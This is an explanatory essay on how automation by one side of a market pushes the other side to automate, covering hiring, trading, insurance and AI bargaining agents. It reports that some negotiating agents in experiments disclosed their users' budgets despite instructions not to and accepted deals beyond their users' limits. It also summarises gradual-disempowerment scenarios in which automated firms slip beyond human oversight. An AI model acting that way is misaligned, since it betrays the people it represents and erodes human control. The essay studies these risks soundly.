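# How one side's automation forces counterparties to automate and removes people from markets

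## What it means for one side's automation to force the other's

Employers and applicants, insurers and hospitals, and buyers and sellers of shares all have to deal with what the other side sends them. When one side automates its part of the work, the other may find that working by hand has become too slow or too expensive, and automate as well. This happened early in stock trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that by the late 2000s automated firms had taken over quoting prices to other traders on most exchanges. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since brought similar pressure to dealings that rely on written text.

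Hiring is one example. Katie Tanner, a human resource consultant in Utah, advertised a remote job at a technology company on LinkedIn and received 400 applications within 12 hours and more than 1,200 within a few days, according to The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025). She took the post down and was still narrowing down the candidates three months later. Her case was extreme, but LinkedIn's chief executive says applications overall are 30% above their pre-pandemic level, as Burleigh reported in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026). Chatbots can put every keyword from a job description into a résumé, and some applicants pay for software that finds jobs and applies to them on its own. Employers who receive more applications than they can read have adopted software that conducts, and sometimes scores, chat and video interviews.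 Applicants then use AI to answer the interview questions, and some employers add automated skill tests.

### Reactive automation, counterparties and rivals

Automation is reactive when a party adopts it because another party's automation has made the manual method too slow, too costly or uninformative. An employer that buys screening software to save on salaries, with no more applicants than before, is not automating reactively.

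That difference is hard to establish from outside because it depends on motive. In a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52% of employers were already using structured AI interviews. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) presents this as a response to the surge in applications, though Greenhouse sells hiring software and has an interest in that reading. Applicants give the opposite explanation. Paddy Lambros, who runs an AI career-agent company, told Paoli for *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (2025) that people who expect no one to read their applications have little reason not to send them out in bulk. Both accounts can be true, and asking who started it may not be very useful.

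One side's automation forces the other side to automate only if continuing by hand on the old terms has become a losing choice and the alternatives to automating are worse. The second condition has to be checked in each market, because a party under pressure can also hire staff, charge a fee or limit what it accepts. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (2026), Andrew Losowsky, an editor at the news organization The Markup, describes receiving more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising a job, many with near-identical answers. He pulled the advertisement from three job boards in less than a day, recruited through his organization's own outreach and filled the post without AI screening. In the Greenhouse poll, 57% of recruiters had added another interview with a human.

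The pressure to automate can come from counterparties or from rivals. A counterparty is on the other side of the transaction, as an employer is to an applicant. A rival is on the same side and competes for the same transaction, as one applicant does with another. An employer that installs screening software because it received 1,200 machine-written applications is responding to its counterparties. A student who starts to mass-produce applications because other students do is responding to rivals, and would have reason to do so even if every employer still read applications by hand. Giving up screening software would therefore be only a partial remedy, because it removes one reason for applicants to automate but leaves the pressure from rivals.

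In stock trading, a single firm can face pressure from its rivals and its counterparty at the same time. When a posted price is outdated, rival firms race each other to buy at it, while their counterparty, the firm that posted the price, tries to withdraw the offer before they reach it.

### Speed, volume and loss of signal

Automation on one side can change the other side's position by acting faster than a person can, sending more than a person can read, or making a once informative message easy to fake.

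Speed is the easiest advantage of automation to see. Most exchanges process each order as soon as it arrives. If a trader has offered shares at £10.00 and news makes them worth £10.02, the first buyer to reach the offer before the trader withdraws it gains two pence a share. This is called latency arbitrage. In London in the autumn of 2015, the winner of such a race beat the first loser by 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) on average, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Hiring more human traders doesn't help a firm win these races, because it doesn't make any of them react faster.

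Speed also makes it harder for people to step in when something goes wrong. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) presents evidence of an abrupt shift from a market of people and machines to an all-machine phase, with frequent crashes that last less than 650 milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) notes that such short time scales severely limit what human staff can do to steady a market. Most of the control people still have over these events therefore has to come beforehand.

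One side's automation can force the other's by producing more material than people have time to review. At five minutes each, 100 applications take a recruiter about a day, and 1,200 take 100 hours. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many institutions had relied on the difficulty of writing to keep their intake manageable. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 when AI made writing easy, though it later reopened.

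The sending side does not need to automate much for this to happen. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand for public services that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. In almost all of them, people used a language model to generate text and did everything else by hand. The collection cannot show how much of each surge AI caused, but making requests easier has increased demand before. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. Schmitz and colleagues also distinguish between increases in the number of requests and in the complexity of each. Limiting how many requests one person may send helps with the number but does little about a complaint that has grown from two pages to twenty. Extra staff help with both, if the receiving side can pay for them.

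Loss of signal, by contrast, can occur without any increase in speed or volume. A costly signal is an action that reveals quality or interest because it is harder for those who lack them. A tailored cover letter used to be one, because an applicant who knew the work and wanted the job could write it in an evening, while one who did not would struggle. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model what happens when AI changes how hard such signals are to produce. Each applicant has a true quality *x*, which the employer cannot observe, and submits a report *r*, such as a letter or a take-home assignment. Reporting above one's true quality has a cost *c*((*r* − *x*)/*θ*), where *c* is a function that rises ever more steeply and *θ* measures how easily the applicant can produce favorable material, a skill that has no value to the employer.

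An example with invented numbers shows how the signal can fail. Let *c* be the square function, and suppose the job is worth 1 to either applicant and the employer requires a report of 10. If *θ* is 4 for everyone, meeting the requirement costs a strong applicant (*x* = 8) 0.25 and would cost a weak one (*x* = 4) 2.25, so the weak applicant doesn't apply. If better tools raise *θ* to 12 for both, the weak applicant can meet the requirement at a cost of 0.25. The employer can still screen out the weak applicant by raising the requirement to just above 16, but meeting it costs the strong applicant more than before. If only the weak applicant has the better tools, no requirement can screen out the weak applicant and keep the strong one, because the weak applicant is willing to report up to 16 and the strong one only up to 12.

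The damage in the model comes from differences in applicants' skill at manipulation. Qian and Yu prove that as this skill varies more among applicants with the same credentials, the hiring rule that is best for employers and applicants together approaches one that considers only credentials and work history. They assume that, among applicants with the same credentials, this skill is unrelated to true quality. Some evidence suggests that AI helps weaker writers most, which would presumably make writing an even less reliable signal of quality. But help with writing can also make applications more informative. A study they cite found that help with the clarity of résumés increased hiring.

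Automated screening helps employers handle more applications, but it is a poor solution when cover letters no longer separate good applicants from bad ones. Employers then need another source of information, which may or may not involve a machine. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on the freelancing site Freelancer responded to AI-written cover letters by giving more weight to workers' past jobs on the platform.

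### Degrees of human involvement

A party that automates a decision must still choose what role, if any, a person keeps in it. Engineers have graded this role for decades, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five levels, from a user who directs every action to an observer who has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. The following degrees are enough for dealings between two parties.

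| What the person does | Example from hiring | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decides each case | A recruiter reads every application | No decision |
| Approves a machine's proposal | Software recommends rejections and a recruiter confirms each one | No decision |
| Reviews a sample | Software rejects applicants and a recruiter later checks one in fifty | The rejection stands |
| Sets the rules and can stop the system | A manager chooses the criteria and can switch the software off | The rejection stands |
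| Has no part | Software rejects applicants and nobody checks or can intervene | The rejection stands |

The last column uses a distinction from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). In the first two rows, the process produces nothing until a person acts. In the third and fourth, it runs by itself, but a person can redirect it. What that person can achieve depends on when they step in. Someone who watches a system live may catch a bad decision before it takes effect. Someone who checks last week's rejections will mostly improve later ones, and someone who sets the rules shapes decisions without seeing any of them. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which acts too fast for a driver to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance.

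A higher row in the table does not guarantee more control. Human oversight here means a person's ability to see, understand, change or stop a decision before it takes effect or soon after. A recruiter who confirms 500 rejections in an hour has about seven seconds for each. That recruiter is formally a gate but oversees very little. A well-prepared colleague with the authority to halt the system may protect applicants better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without showing that the human has any effect on what the system decides.

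### Losing jobs and losing oversight

Automation can take away people's jobs or their oversight of decisions, and either can happen without the other. In the Greenhouse poll, 45% of employers reported that AI interviews had let them spend more time with shortlisted candidates, so recruiters in those firms still have work. But automated filters can keep an application from ever reaching a person (Axios, 2026), so a firm can have busy recruiters while its software rejects other applicants unsupervised.

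Automation can also eliminate jobs while people keep making the decisions. Software that only schedules interviews and answers questions about pay and hours may eliminate a coordinator's job while a recruiter still reads every application. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people or software make the decisions, and a rule that keeps a person involved in the decision may save very few jobs.

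### Four markets

Stock trading has the longest record. Firms buy and sell through programs, and high-frequency traders, who compete to act within millionths of a second, put pressure on both counterparties and rivals.

In hiring, many applicants now write their applications with language models, while employers use language models to screen them. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) call this an all-AI setting in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Employers receive more applications at the same time as the applications become less informative about the applicants, so it is hard to tell which change an employer is responding to.

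Hospitals and doctors have disputes with insurers over payment of medical claims and prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before it will cover a treatment. Insurers can use software to review and refuse requests, and hospitals and doctors can use it to write requests and appeals.

In customer service, a company may direct callers to a chatbot, and a customer may use a program to wait on hold, argue for a refund or cancel a subscription. The customer can often also switch to a competitor that still has people answering the phone.

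## The view that each step compels the next until no person decides

Some AI researchers think competition will push people out of routine work first and then out of decisions, until they no longer decide anything that matters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, predict that decision-makers in business, government and culture will all face pressure to reduce human involvement: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, describes companies replacing human managers with AI because holding out would put them at an immediate disadvantage, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority."

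In this view, each party makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing, but together they reach a result that none of them wanted. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being foolish or malicious, or on an AI system seeking power.

### A game between an applicant and an employer

Economists call two parties' choices strategic complements when one party doing more of something increases what the other gains by doing more of it too. If automation works this way, each side has more reason to automate as the other automates more. A game with invented payoffs shows how that could happen in hiring. Each cell lists the applicant's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

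| | A person reads the application | A machine reads the application |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant writes it by hand | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Applicant automates it | 8, 2 | 3, 4 |

The applicant does better by automating whatever the employer does. If a person reads the application, automating raises the applicant's payoff from 6 to 8, because the applicant saves effort and still gets a careful reading. If a machine reads it, automating raises the payoff from 2 to 3. The employer does better with a human reader if a person wrote the application (6 rather than 5), but with a machine if the application is automated (4 rather than 2). So the applicant automates and the employer responds by automating too. The applicant then gets 3 and the employer 4, though each would get 6 if neither automated.

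With these payoffs, only the employer automates in response to the other side. The employer's gain from automating rises from −1 to 2 when the applicant automates, while the applicant's gain falls from 2 to 1 when the employer does. Automation is therefore a strategic complement for the employer but not for the applicant. If the employer went back to reading applications by hand, the applicant would keep automating and would gain more from it.

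The result also depends on the applicant treating the employer's method as fixed. Suppose there were only one applicant, and the employer chose how to read the application after seeing how it was written. An applicant who foresaw this would write by hand, get a human reader and earn 6 instead of 3. Real applicants can't count on that, because one applicant out of 1,200 writing by hand won't change how the employer reads the applications. Rivalry among applicants therefore helps keep both sides in the worse outcome, even though the game has only two players.

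*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models this kind of rivalry among research assistants competing for a fixed number of doctoral places. When AI makes all of them more productive, more of them can send strong signals, so each signal helps its sender less. The assistants can end up worse off despite getting more done.

A real employer also has more than two options. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026), recruiters can favor applicants who have fewer papers but pass an interview that tests their understanding, or they can require both a long publication list and a passed interview. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong credentials without asking them for a letter or assignment, and letting some of the others qualify by submitting one. If the applicant's payoff from automating fell by more than 2, writing by hand would be the better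 choice whichever way the employer read, and the employer would go back to human readers.

### How the pressure could spread through an economy

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch gives a detailed fictional account of how this process could run to its end. Critch is an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader. In his story, companies first buy software that recommends business decisions. Managers then discover that the software can direct their staff, and they hand over most of their own work to it. Companies that hold back fall behind their rivals.

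Counterparties then add to the pressure to automate. Highly automated companies negotiate and close deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing eventually supply each other with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. Banks run by people can't keep up with the transactions. In one version of the story, the companies switch to digital currencies. In another, some banks automate and win the companies' business.

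Governments also struggle to keep up. Regulators demand more detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose influence. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time people agree that they don't, everyone depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

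Critch tells the story three ways, with different parties automating at different points, to show that the order hardly matters. If engineers automate before managers, or banks adapt instead of losing their customers, competition still favors whoever is faster. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off for a while. Fixing or closing a single company would therefore not be enough, so he suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

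Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story and distinguish two reasons for handing control to machines. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer automated trading partners because deals with them close sooner. A company run by people could therefore match its rivals on price and still lose business because its partners don't want to wait for it.

The story is less convincing when it claims that the companies stop serving people. A company can be fully automated and still pay its human shareholders and obey its board. Boards might lose control because consulting them takes time, and a board that wants its company to keep up asks to be consulted less often. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but it is harder to see why board members would give up the power to stop a company that was using up their own drinking water.

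Kulveit and colleagues give a broader reason why the usual corrections might fail. They argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. About 60% of US economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and much of their power to strike, boycott or buy what they want.

They also describe incentives other than rivalry. A company can copy a program for the cost of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for software. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, leaving employers with fewer people to hire.

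Governments would normally step in, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments' incentives to change too. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states depend little on taxpayers. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying. If people then relied on the government to share out AI profits, they would become more dependent on it as it needed them less.

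Hendrycks and colleagues focus on why the change might be hard to undo. In their account, AI starts with emails and administrative tasks and later supervises departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armed forces face a similar problem, because a military that gave up AI would be weaker than its opponents.

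Proponents of this view compare dependence on automation to a society's reliance on its power grid. The comparison supports the claim that shutting down such a system would do enormous damage, but not the claim that people no longer control it. Engineers still operate the grid, and governments still regulate it.

These accounts are arguments about what could happen, and most of their proponents think people can still prevent it. Critch and Russell call for regulatory foresight and coordination. Kulveit and colleagues also think intervention is possible, but they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

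### Why rivals may automate more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might not hold back from automating even if everyone can see where this is heading. In the model, identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Every automated job saves the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of AI, but each job is harder to automate than the last. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and the firms share the lost sales equally.

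One numerical example has seven firms. In dollar terms, if the wage is $100, AI does the same work for $30, so automating a job saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35, half of the $70 in income that the worker doesn't recover. The firm that automates the job bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5, and its six rivals bear the other $30.

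A firm therefore keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI to one more job reaches $65. In the example this cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last, so each firm automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. By the model's profit formula, this would add about $6.10 in profit per original job, compared with about $1.60 at 65%. Workers are also worse off at 65%, because more of them are out of a job.

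Let *s* be the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* the sales the industry loses as a result, *N* the number of firms and *k* how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the best share for all the firms together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, provided both shares are between 0 and 100%. The gap, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competing firms.

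A tax on automation can close the gap by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose. In the example, a tax of $30 per automated job lowers every firm's automation from 65% to 35%. A basic income paid to everyone would raise sales by a fixed amount, and a tax on profits would take the same proportion however many jobs a firm automated. Neither would change the number of jobs that is most profitable to automate. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit from breaking the agreement.

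Giving workers a share of profits and retraining them both narrow the gap, so the claim that only a tax works needs some qualification. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the gap disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income, and that firms automate too little if those workers end up earning more than before. They consider this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have lost a lot of earnings over a long period. Better AI could also require a higher tax. If AI increases output as well as cutting costs, each firm has the added incentive of taking sales from its rivals.

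The size of the effect depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Half their income is a high figure for any one industry, since call-center workers, for example, spend little of their pay on call-center services. Half is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where a single firm would bear almost none of the loss it causes.

This model is about rivals, and no counterparty in it responds by automating. In its basic form, it doesn't show rivals forcing each other to automate either. Each firm would automate 65% of its jobs even if the other six automated none, because their automation reduces its sales without changing the most profitable number of jobs for it to automate. Because the model counts only jobs, it also can't show whether people lose oversight of decisions.

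### Could people restore oversight?

Even if every firm has to automate, people may still be able to restore human oversight. One can rule this out only by assuming that nobody can coordinate, that oversight always costs too much to keep, and that no customer will pay to have a person involved.

*The AI Layoff Trap* itself proposes a coordinated remedy, a government tax on all firms, because the firms it describes can't keep a voluntary agreement. A law requiring human oversight from every competitor would likewise remove much of the disadvantage of providing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the more such a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and that countries without the rule may gain an advantage. This is a serious problem for businesses that can move abroad, but it matters less for a local hospital hiring a nurse, because the hospital and its patients stay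 where they are.

The cost of human oversight depends on how many decisions a person reviews. Suppose software can screen a job application for 10 cents and a recruiter's review costs $3. Reviewing every application raises the cost of each to $3.10, which gives a large advantage to a rival that skips the review. Reviewing one in fifty raises the average cost to 16 cents. An extra six cents per application is unlikely to put a firm out of business, and the reviews may pay for themselves if they catch a fault that would have led to a lawsuit or the loss of good candidates.

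Competition therefore threatens case-by-case review much more than it threatens sampling or setting rules in advance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict oversight will become uncompetitive. Weaker forms of oversight might survive, though they do less for an applicant whom the software has wrongly rejected.

People are too slow to approve each order in stock trading, but they can still set limits beforehand and sometimes repair the damage later. According to Critch and Russell, trading programs briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off US share values in the flash crash of 2010, and people repaired damage afterward.

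Customers might also preserve some human service. In the production web story, companies that insist on human workers fail because they can't match their competitors' prices. If enough customers will pay more to deal with a person, some of those companies survive. But some customers can't choose, such as a patient whose employer picks an insurer that has no human reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues would add that people who have lost their wages can't pay extra, but that doesn't explain why human service would disappear before AI has replaced much of the workforce.

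Loss of skills could keep firms from returning decisions to people even if the competitive pressure went away. If a law or a customer requires decisions to be made by hand, a firm that has kept a few people in practice can expand their role. Otherwise, it has to train new people first, and by then it may have nobody left who knows the work well enough to teach it.

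## The view that automation on both sides is a gain and people move to other work

A party forced to automate may still gain from it. Once most of a shop's customers had telephones, the shop needed one too, and it was probably glad of the extra orders. In this view, automation on both sides of a transaction is ordinary technical progress. Transactions become cheaper, both sides share the saving, and the people who used to handle them find other work.

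Changing one cell of the game between the applicant and the employer shows that this is possible. In the original game, both automated and got 3 and 4, although each would have got 6 if neither had. Suppose that automation on both sides instead gives the applicant 7 and the employer 8, perhaps because the employer's software spots good candidates whom a tired recruiter would miss, and that the other payoffs stay the same. Whatever the employer does, the applicant still does better by automating. An employer who has a person read automated applications still gets only 2, so the employer has to automate too. Both now get more than the 6 they would get if neither automated.

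The pressure on the employer to automate is no weaker than before. The employer's automation now puts pressure on the applicant too, because it raises the applicant's gain from automating from 2 to 5, instead of lowering it from 2 to 1 as before. Figures on how many firms and applicants use AI therefore can't show whether they are better off. That requires measuring results, such as how long jobs stay open and how well new employees perform.

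The game also leaves out the recruiter who used to read the applications, and it has only one applicant. If the number of jobs is fixed, applicants as a group gain only by spending less effort or by getting jobs that suit them better.

### Why people would let agents deal for them

The case for expecting payoffs like 7 and 8 starts from transaction costs, the expenses of using a market. These include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that such costs are central to how businesses are organized. A company may employ its own staff for a task because finding and supervising an outside supplier is too much trouble.

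Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, could do most of this work at very low cost. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the five economists, works for Amazon.) They expect people to use AI agents for the same reasons they use human ones: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the person wants to stay anonymous. Some people will accept a slightly worse gas grill if an agent saves them an afternoon of comparing prices.

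Agents should catch on first in markets where people already pay intermediaries, such as real estate and job search. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who deal in houses every day, and an agent could make up some of that difference. It could also bargain with many sellers at once and start months earlier than a person would. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, layout and many other things that are hard to put into instructions.

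Some of the benefit to customers would come at the expense of firms. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from this. Agents that chose better contracts would cut those profits. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond by investing more in what customers want, but a firm that relies on its customers' mistakes for profit could easily end up worse off.

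### Markets that would need agents on both sides

Market designs that are impractical without automation provide better evidence that both sides could gain. One is deferred acceptance, a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market, every applicant first applies to their favorite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Employers can drop someone they were keeping if a better applicant arrives. The process ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

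The result is stable, meaning no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Applicants also can't do better by lying about their preferences. But the method requires each side to rank the other, and no one can rank thousands of jobs by hand. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that applicants and employers could describe what they want in ordinary language and let agents work out the rankings. People would then set the criteria instead of judging each case.

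Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. An applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer reads something into it. If all applicants' agents asked every employer every legally permitted question, asking would reveal nothing about any one applicant.

### Harms that its proponents expect

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cause congestion, such as the flood of AI-written applications that some employers already face, and they don't claim that agents will improve every market. They say that adopting agents can be sensible for each person and firm and still lead to a poor result overall, as happened in the original game.

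They also expect firms to make prices harder to compare. Prices for the same product still differ widely online, though many economists once thought the internet would push sellers toward a single price. When products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because customers who find exactly what they want are less likely to switch. Agents could strengthen this effect. An agent that tells a seller a lot about its user's tastes may get a product that suits the user better, but it also helps the seller work out how much that user would pay.

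How much customers gain from using an agent depends largely on who controls it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer controls and can take from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may work more smoothly on its own site, but it may steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most.

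In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the paper, the economist David Rothschild expects customers to end up with their own agents that deal directly with businesses' agents. He worries that large platforms will prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with theirs, which would let them keep most of the gains. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

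Rothschild divides the change into three rough stages. People first use agents for single tasks, then spend the time they save on other parts of the same job, as when a salesperson spends less time on email and more with clients. Finally, businesses redesign the whole process around agents, which he expects to bring large numbers of tiny transactions that would never be worth a person's time, such as sales of content for less than a cent. No people would take part in these markets, but automation wouldn't have displaced anyone from them.

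### Experiments with agents as buyer and seller

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested language models bargaining for both sides. They sampled 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, and had nine models play buyer and seller against each other and against copies of themselves. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away. The agents took turns until the buyer accepted or refused, or 30 rounds had passed.

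To measure what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, as the baseline. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of about 6%. Three weaker models paid between 1% and 2% more when they bought from it. They did much worse as sellers, taking in 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. These losses are percentages of the sale price, so they can take up much of a seller's profit. If a dealer paid $20,000 for a car that would otherwise sell for $25,000, a 14% lower price would cut the profit from $5,000 to $1,500.

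Some users lost money because their agents made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and below cost in about 8% as a seller. Several models revealed their budget to the seller despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the list price. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across the five budgets.

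*LLM Rationalis?* also found large differences between models. In this 2025 test, AI negotiators bargained over a house, sometimes with one side at a disadvantage, such as a buyer with a growing family and no other house to consider. GPT-4.1-nano often took the whole available gain as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from the stronger position.

All these models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer simple errors. The gap between good and cheap agents may outlast those errors. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better deals in both roles. Shahidi and colleagues think spending more on an agent will eventually bring little extra benefit, in which case a free one might be nearly as good. Until then, a shopper with a small model on a phone could face a retailer with a much stronger one.

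These results are weaker evidence against two-sided automation than they may seem. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every dollar a seller lost went to the buyer, so the design could show who won but not whether both sides gained. It also didn't count the time users would save. Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with an ideal negotiator instead of the people those agents would replace. Many people overpay for cars when they bargain for themselves, and this experiment had no human bargainers for comparison.

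Savings in time may also disappear when the two sides are opponents. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that advanced AI won't by default help people get the legal outcomes they want for less. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the article (2026) lists adversarial dynamics as one of three obstacles. If both parties to a lawsuit can produce twice as many arguments for the same money, each must also answer twice as many, and neither is more likely to win.

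### Whether people move into supervision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that article, are nonetheless optimistic about people's place in an automated economy. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes but took decades to do so. They predict that more and more of people's work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Factory work changed in a similar way, from making things by hand to monitoring assembly lines and dealing with breakdowns. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the truck, secure the load and talk to customers, and these tasks are harder to automate than highway driving.

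They expect firms to keep control of AI mostly because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of the more pessimistic view. They write that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. But while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually eliminate human influence, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in charge through audits, live monitoring and systems that shut down automatically when something goes wrong. They also want regulation to support these measures,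 because companies in many industries have cut corners on safety when someone else paid for the accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the possible harm. They think this is partly because harm is hard to trace to a product, which is much easier after a car crash. Hiring is more like social media in this respect. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects rarely finds out why, and the employer never learns how good that applicant would have been. Employers therefore have less reason to fix such errors than Waymo has to prevent crashes.

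Even if firms keep control, supervision may not employ many people. If a recruiter checks only one application in fifty, the employer needs far fewer hours of reading than before, unless applications increase fiftyfold or each check takes much longer. The share of jobs that involve supervising AI could rise while the total number of jobs falls.

The pace of change matters too, because people need time to retrain. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports research in which AI improved steadily across a broad range of workplace tasks rather than in sudden jumps, giving workers time to prepare. But even steady improvement can outpace a person learning a new occupation.

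In more recent work, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how much will have to change. Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but allows that something could break the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects future jobs to be radically different. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and that institutions need serious reform. The economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make them more capable. If they are right, the move to other work depends partly on what developers choose to build.

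### Findings that would count against this view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a market where both sides had automated and were spending more than before, but neither was getting better results. In hiring, jobs would take as long to fill as before and employees would leave just as soon. A lower cost per application wouldn't be enough to show a gain, because total spending could still rise if the number of applications grew faster than the cost of each one fell.

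A market could also become more efficient while one side lost. If people with cheap agents kept getting worse deals than they used to get by bargaining for themselves, automation wouldn't be a gain for both sides, however much it saved in total.

Testing the claim about work requires following the same people for several years. The claim would fail if most former recruiters or claims clerks ended up unemployed or in worse-paid jobs, even if total employment did not fall. The claim about control would be doubtful if firms with careless oversight kept growing without losing customers or facing consequences for their mistakes.

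Early trouble is much weaker evidence, because in both versions of the game the employer does worst when the applicant has automated and a person still reads the applications. Employers who complain about floods of machine-written applications may be at that stage, so their complaints are consistent with either outcome.

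## The view that the rules of a market create the race

In the games between the applicant and the employer, the payoffs were given. Market designers, economists who study how a market's rules affect behavior, ask where such payoffs come from. In their view, machines push people out where the rules reward whoever acts fastest or sends the most, and different rules could weaken the race without restricting the technology. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) applies this view to AI agents and argues that speed races, collusion and other failures may emerge from how agents and rules interact.

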